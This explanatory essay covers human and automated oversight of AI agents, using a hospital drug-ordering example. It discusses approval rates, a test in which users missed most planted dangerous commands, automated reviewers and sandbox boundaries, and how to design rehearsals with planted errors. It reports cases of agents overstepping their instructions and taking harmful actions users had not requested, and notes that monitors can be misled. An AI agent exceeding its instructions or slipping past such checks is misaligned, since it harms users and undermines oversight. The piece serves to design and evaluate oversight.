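Their paper is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Research on automation bias goes back decades, but much of the evidence on agents comes from developers' own reports. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is a different task from checking drug orders. They also discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that search engine users judge results, whereas agent users are asked to authorise actions within a long plan. This difference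 is real, but it doesn't show how much people can adapt.

Because these problems appear at different times, one short test can't detect them all. The hospital has to test during the first few reviews, at the end of a full session, and after months of use.

### How developers supervise their agents

Software developers were among the first people to work with agents every day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Twelve were Microsoft employees, and 12 of the 17 used agents daily. They described four kinds of supervision:

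- **Control before prompting:** They set permissions, listed forbidden actions and maintained a file of standing instructions.
- **Joint planning:** They drafted a plan with the agent, questioned its choices and split the work into small tasks.
- **Monitoring:** They rarely watched the agent work. Some became suspicious only when it ran for unusually long.
- **Review afterwards:** They read the code, tested it or asked another model to judge it. They talked about this more than any other kind of supervision.

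The researchers suspect that developers did little monitoring because they gave agents small, short tasks. The interviews therefore don't show that people can ignore an agent that works for hours. One developer also said that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If the hospital's agents behave the same way, people at a control point designed for correcting work in progress will in practice only be able to stop it.

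Reading everything took too long, so the developers used shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed the plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Similarly, a deputy pharmacist with no experience of children's doses could read a request carefully and still be unable to judge it.

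The researchers regard these shortcuts as a reasonable response to too much material. Their study is small, and most of the participants worked for companies with plenty of money and tools. It also relies on what people said about their work, so it can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

### What an approval rate can show

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked most users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many people click by reflex.

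They may well do so, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it. If a reviewer never refuses a correct request, her approval rate is 1 − *p* × *d*, where *p* is again the share of wrong requests and *d* her detection rate. Three very different situations give the same result:

| Requests that are wrong | Errors she catches | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% |
| 6% | 50% | 97% |
| 30% | 10% | 97% |

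Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every action if nearly every action deserved approval. Most of what agents do is fairly harmless. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified only 0.8% of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents as irreversible. The permission prompts covered different actions, but this result suggests that a careful user would seldom need to refuse.

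OpenAI's figures show the same thing for an automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may act outside its sandbox. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests. In a separate test, it refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions.

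People may also supervise in ways that approvals don't record. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving each step to stepping in when necessary. These figures support the idea that users adapt, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. In 32% of interruptions users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much.

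### What happened when testers saw a dangerous command

Measuring the detection rate requires errors known in advance. For the August announcement, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, once per session, replaced the displayed text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the display changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured.

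Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that classifies each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

This is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97% approval rate, but it has limits. The testers worked in an artificial project where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and a developer might read more carefully when her own files are at risk. People who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through quickly from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. And Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it was announcing the automatic check as a replacement for manual approval.

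People caught only six commands that the automatic check missed. Together they would have caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for software alone, so human approval added almost nothing in that setting. A hospital that plans to use both might gain more, since a pharmacist has information about patients that the software lacks, but the hospital would have to measure that.

### Better approvals, firmer boundaries or less delegation

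Mitchell and colleagues want fewer, better-prepared approvals. Software would first check anything that needs no judgement. The agent would then finish a logical unit of work and present related actions together. The reviewer would also get questions that make her think, such as what evidence would change her mind. The fall in detection during long sessions supports asking less often. But even early in a session the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fewer prompts would not have been enough. Better preparation might help more, but Mitchell and colleagues take most of their proposals from research on other kinds of software and don't test them on people who supervise agents.

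Anthropic and OpenAI have moved much of the supervision away from individual actions. In a 2026 article, Anthropic describes supervising what an agent can do instead of what it does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) had introduced limits on the files and network connections that Claude Code can use. OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions shows how much work such boundaries can save. The agent carried out 9,280 inside its sandbox, the reviewing agent approved 713 more and refused seven, and only three reached a person.

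Some evidence also supports moving supervision to plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of permission requests. They evidently read plans more critically, though a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach rather than because she found an error. The developers who treated a plan as a record of the agent's work hadn't checked that the work matched the plan.

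The companies' evidence that automation is safer comes partly from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But a model graded the sessions, users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. The automatic check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic says the check usually detected the danger in these cases but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewing agent can also be misled and offers no guarantee. Boundaries can fail too, and Anthropic says many of its most surprising security failures occurred at them.

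For the hospital, the main limit of a boundary is that it doesn't prevent a wrong dose. Software can stop the ordering agent from sending patient data to a supplier, which the agent should never do, but it can't forbid all substitutions, because making them is the agent's job.

Others conclude that some tasks should stay with people. Zhu and Cai would widen an agent's powers only where there is evidence that someone can detect failures, recover safely and keep effective control, and they don't count an available takeover button as such evidence. They present this requirement as a principle for decisions, not as a finding that any particular task is unsuitable for agents. Their review finds that published work documents recovery and independent checking less well than agents' growing ability to act. Missing evidence is a good reason to be cautious about replacing people with agents, but the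 hospital should also count the mistakes staff make without agents. If a pharmacist working alone gets more doses wrong than the pharmacist and agents together, keeping the agents out would harm patients.

Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally, but that advice is hard to follow if people review as badly as its testers did. The hospital's choice between relying on the pharmacist, improving her screen and stopping the agent from making substitutions depends on how many errors she catches with her own screen and workload.

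### A rehearsal with known errors

The hospital can run a rehearsal as follows:

1. Run prototype agents on last year's shortages, with no connection to suppliers or the live prescribing system. If the agents aren't ready, a script can produce their requests.
2. Have someone other than the reviewer plant errors taken from the hazard analysis, such as an old catalogue strength, a wrong dose conversion or a substitute that hasn't reached the wards.
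3. Use the real screen, the real time limit and the usual interruptions. A quiet room with no telephone would make the results look too good.
4. Tell the staff that the rehearsal contains errors, but not how many or where.
5. Let some errors through on purpose, and see how long staff take to notice and repair them.

The detection rate is the main result, but the hospital should record several others:

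- **Quality of correction:** If the pharmacist notices a double dose and then enters a quarter of the right one, she has detected the error without making the patient safe.
- **Wrong refusals:** A reviewer who refuses everything catches every error and leaves the wards without drugs.
- **Time:** The average can hide a problem. If easy requests take one minute and hard ones take nine, a limit of three minutes fails where it matters.
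- **Workload:** A short questionnaire after each session can show that she kept up only by working at a pace she couldn't sustain.
- **Recovery:** The clock runs until staff have restored the old entry, found every order that depended on the wrong one, and continued the work by hand.

The share of requests with planted errors affects both the length of the test and its result. If the hospital plants errors in 2% of requests, the error rate it expects, it will need 1,100 requests to include 22 errors, which takes 55 days at 20 reviews a day. At 10%, the test takes 11 days, but the frequent errors will probably keep the pharmacist more alert than she would be in normal work. A poor result at 10% is therefore more convincing than a good one.

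Mitchell and colleagues suggest continuing to plant known errors after launch, and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. In a live system, the software must remove each planted error before it can take effect, even if the reviewer approves it. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the figures to rate staff, a pharmacist may leave a request open for two more minutes without reading it.

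### How many errors to plant

Suppose the hospital wants evidence that the pharmacist catches more than 80% of errors, the rate it assumed when it decided which actions need approval. If her true rate were exactly 80% and each error gave her an independent chance, she would catch all of 14 planted errors with probability

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

If a reviewer catches all 14 errors, designers can reject a true detection rate of 80% or less at the 5% level, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044. Thirteen errors are too few, because 0.8¹³ is about 0.055.

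The test is short but strict. A pharmacist who really catches 95% of errors has only a 49% chance of a perfect score, so the hospital would reject a good design about half the time. Planting more errors lets it allow a miss or two:

| Errors planted | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if she catches 80% | Chance of passing if she catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 49% |
| 22 | 1 | 4.8% | 70% |
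| 30 | 2 | 4.4% | 81% |

The hospital must choose a row of the table before the rehearsal. If it plans a test with 14 errors, sees the reviewer miss one and then adds eight more errors, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has a better chance of passing than the table shows.

For drugs where a wrong dose could kill, 80% is too low a standard. To reject a catch rate of 95% or less, she would have to catch 59 errors in a row. A hospital that can't run such a long test shouldn't claim that her approval is that reliable.

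A pass also applies only to the people and errors in the test. Testing the pharmacist on fourteen wrong strengths gives little evidence of whether she would catch wrong wards, and no evidence about her deputy. Her misses may also not be independent. If she doesn't know that one ward measures doses by volume, she may miss every error that depends on that fact.

### When the reviewer misses too many

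Suppose the hospital plants 22 errors and allows one miss. Eleven are wrong dose conversions, and eleven are substitutes that don't suit a particular ward. The pharmacist catches ten of the wrong conversions but only three of the unsuitable substitutes. Afterwards she explains that checking how a ward measures its doses means opening another program, which takes two minutes, so she usually skips it. The designers should change the information on her screen before they consider more training.

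In a second rehearsal, with new errors and the ward's units on the screen, she catches 19 of 22. All three misses come in the last quarter of her hour, which contained six of the 22 errors. If timing made no difference, all three would fall there only about 1.3% of the time. The designers noticed this pattern after the fact, so it suggests that her workload contributed to the misses but doesn't prove it. They could split the hour into two sessions or let software settle more of the simple cases.

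She then catches 21 of the 22 errors and passes. But this was her third attempt, and a reviewer with an 80% chance of catching each error would have about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three tries. The hospital should repeat the test once on the final design, with fresh errors, and count only that result. It should test the deputy separately.

Other results suggest moving the control point. If the pharmacist catches a wrong strength only after three agents have used it, and staff then need an hour to find the affected orders, she should check new strengths when they enter the shared record. If the procurement officer can spot mistakes in supplier emails but usually reads the emails after they are sent, the system should hold them until she has read them.

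If none of these changes raises the detection rate enough, the hospital can reverse the roles for the most dangerous drugs, so that the pharmacist chooses the substitute and converts the dose while the software checks her calculation. She would handle fewer cases in her hour but keep practising the skill she needs when the agents fail.
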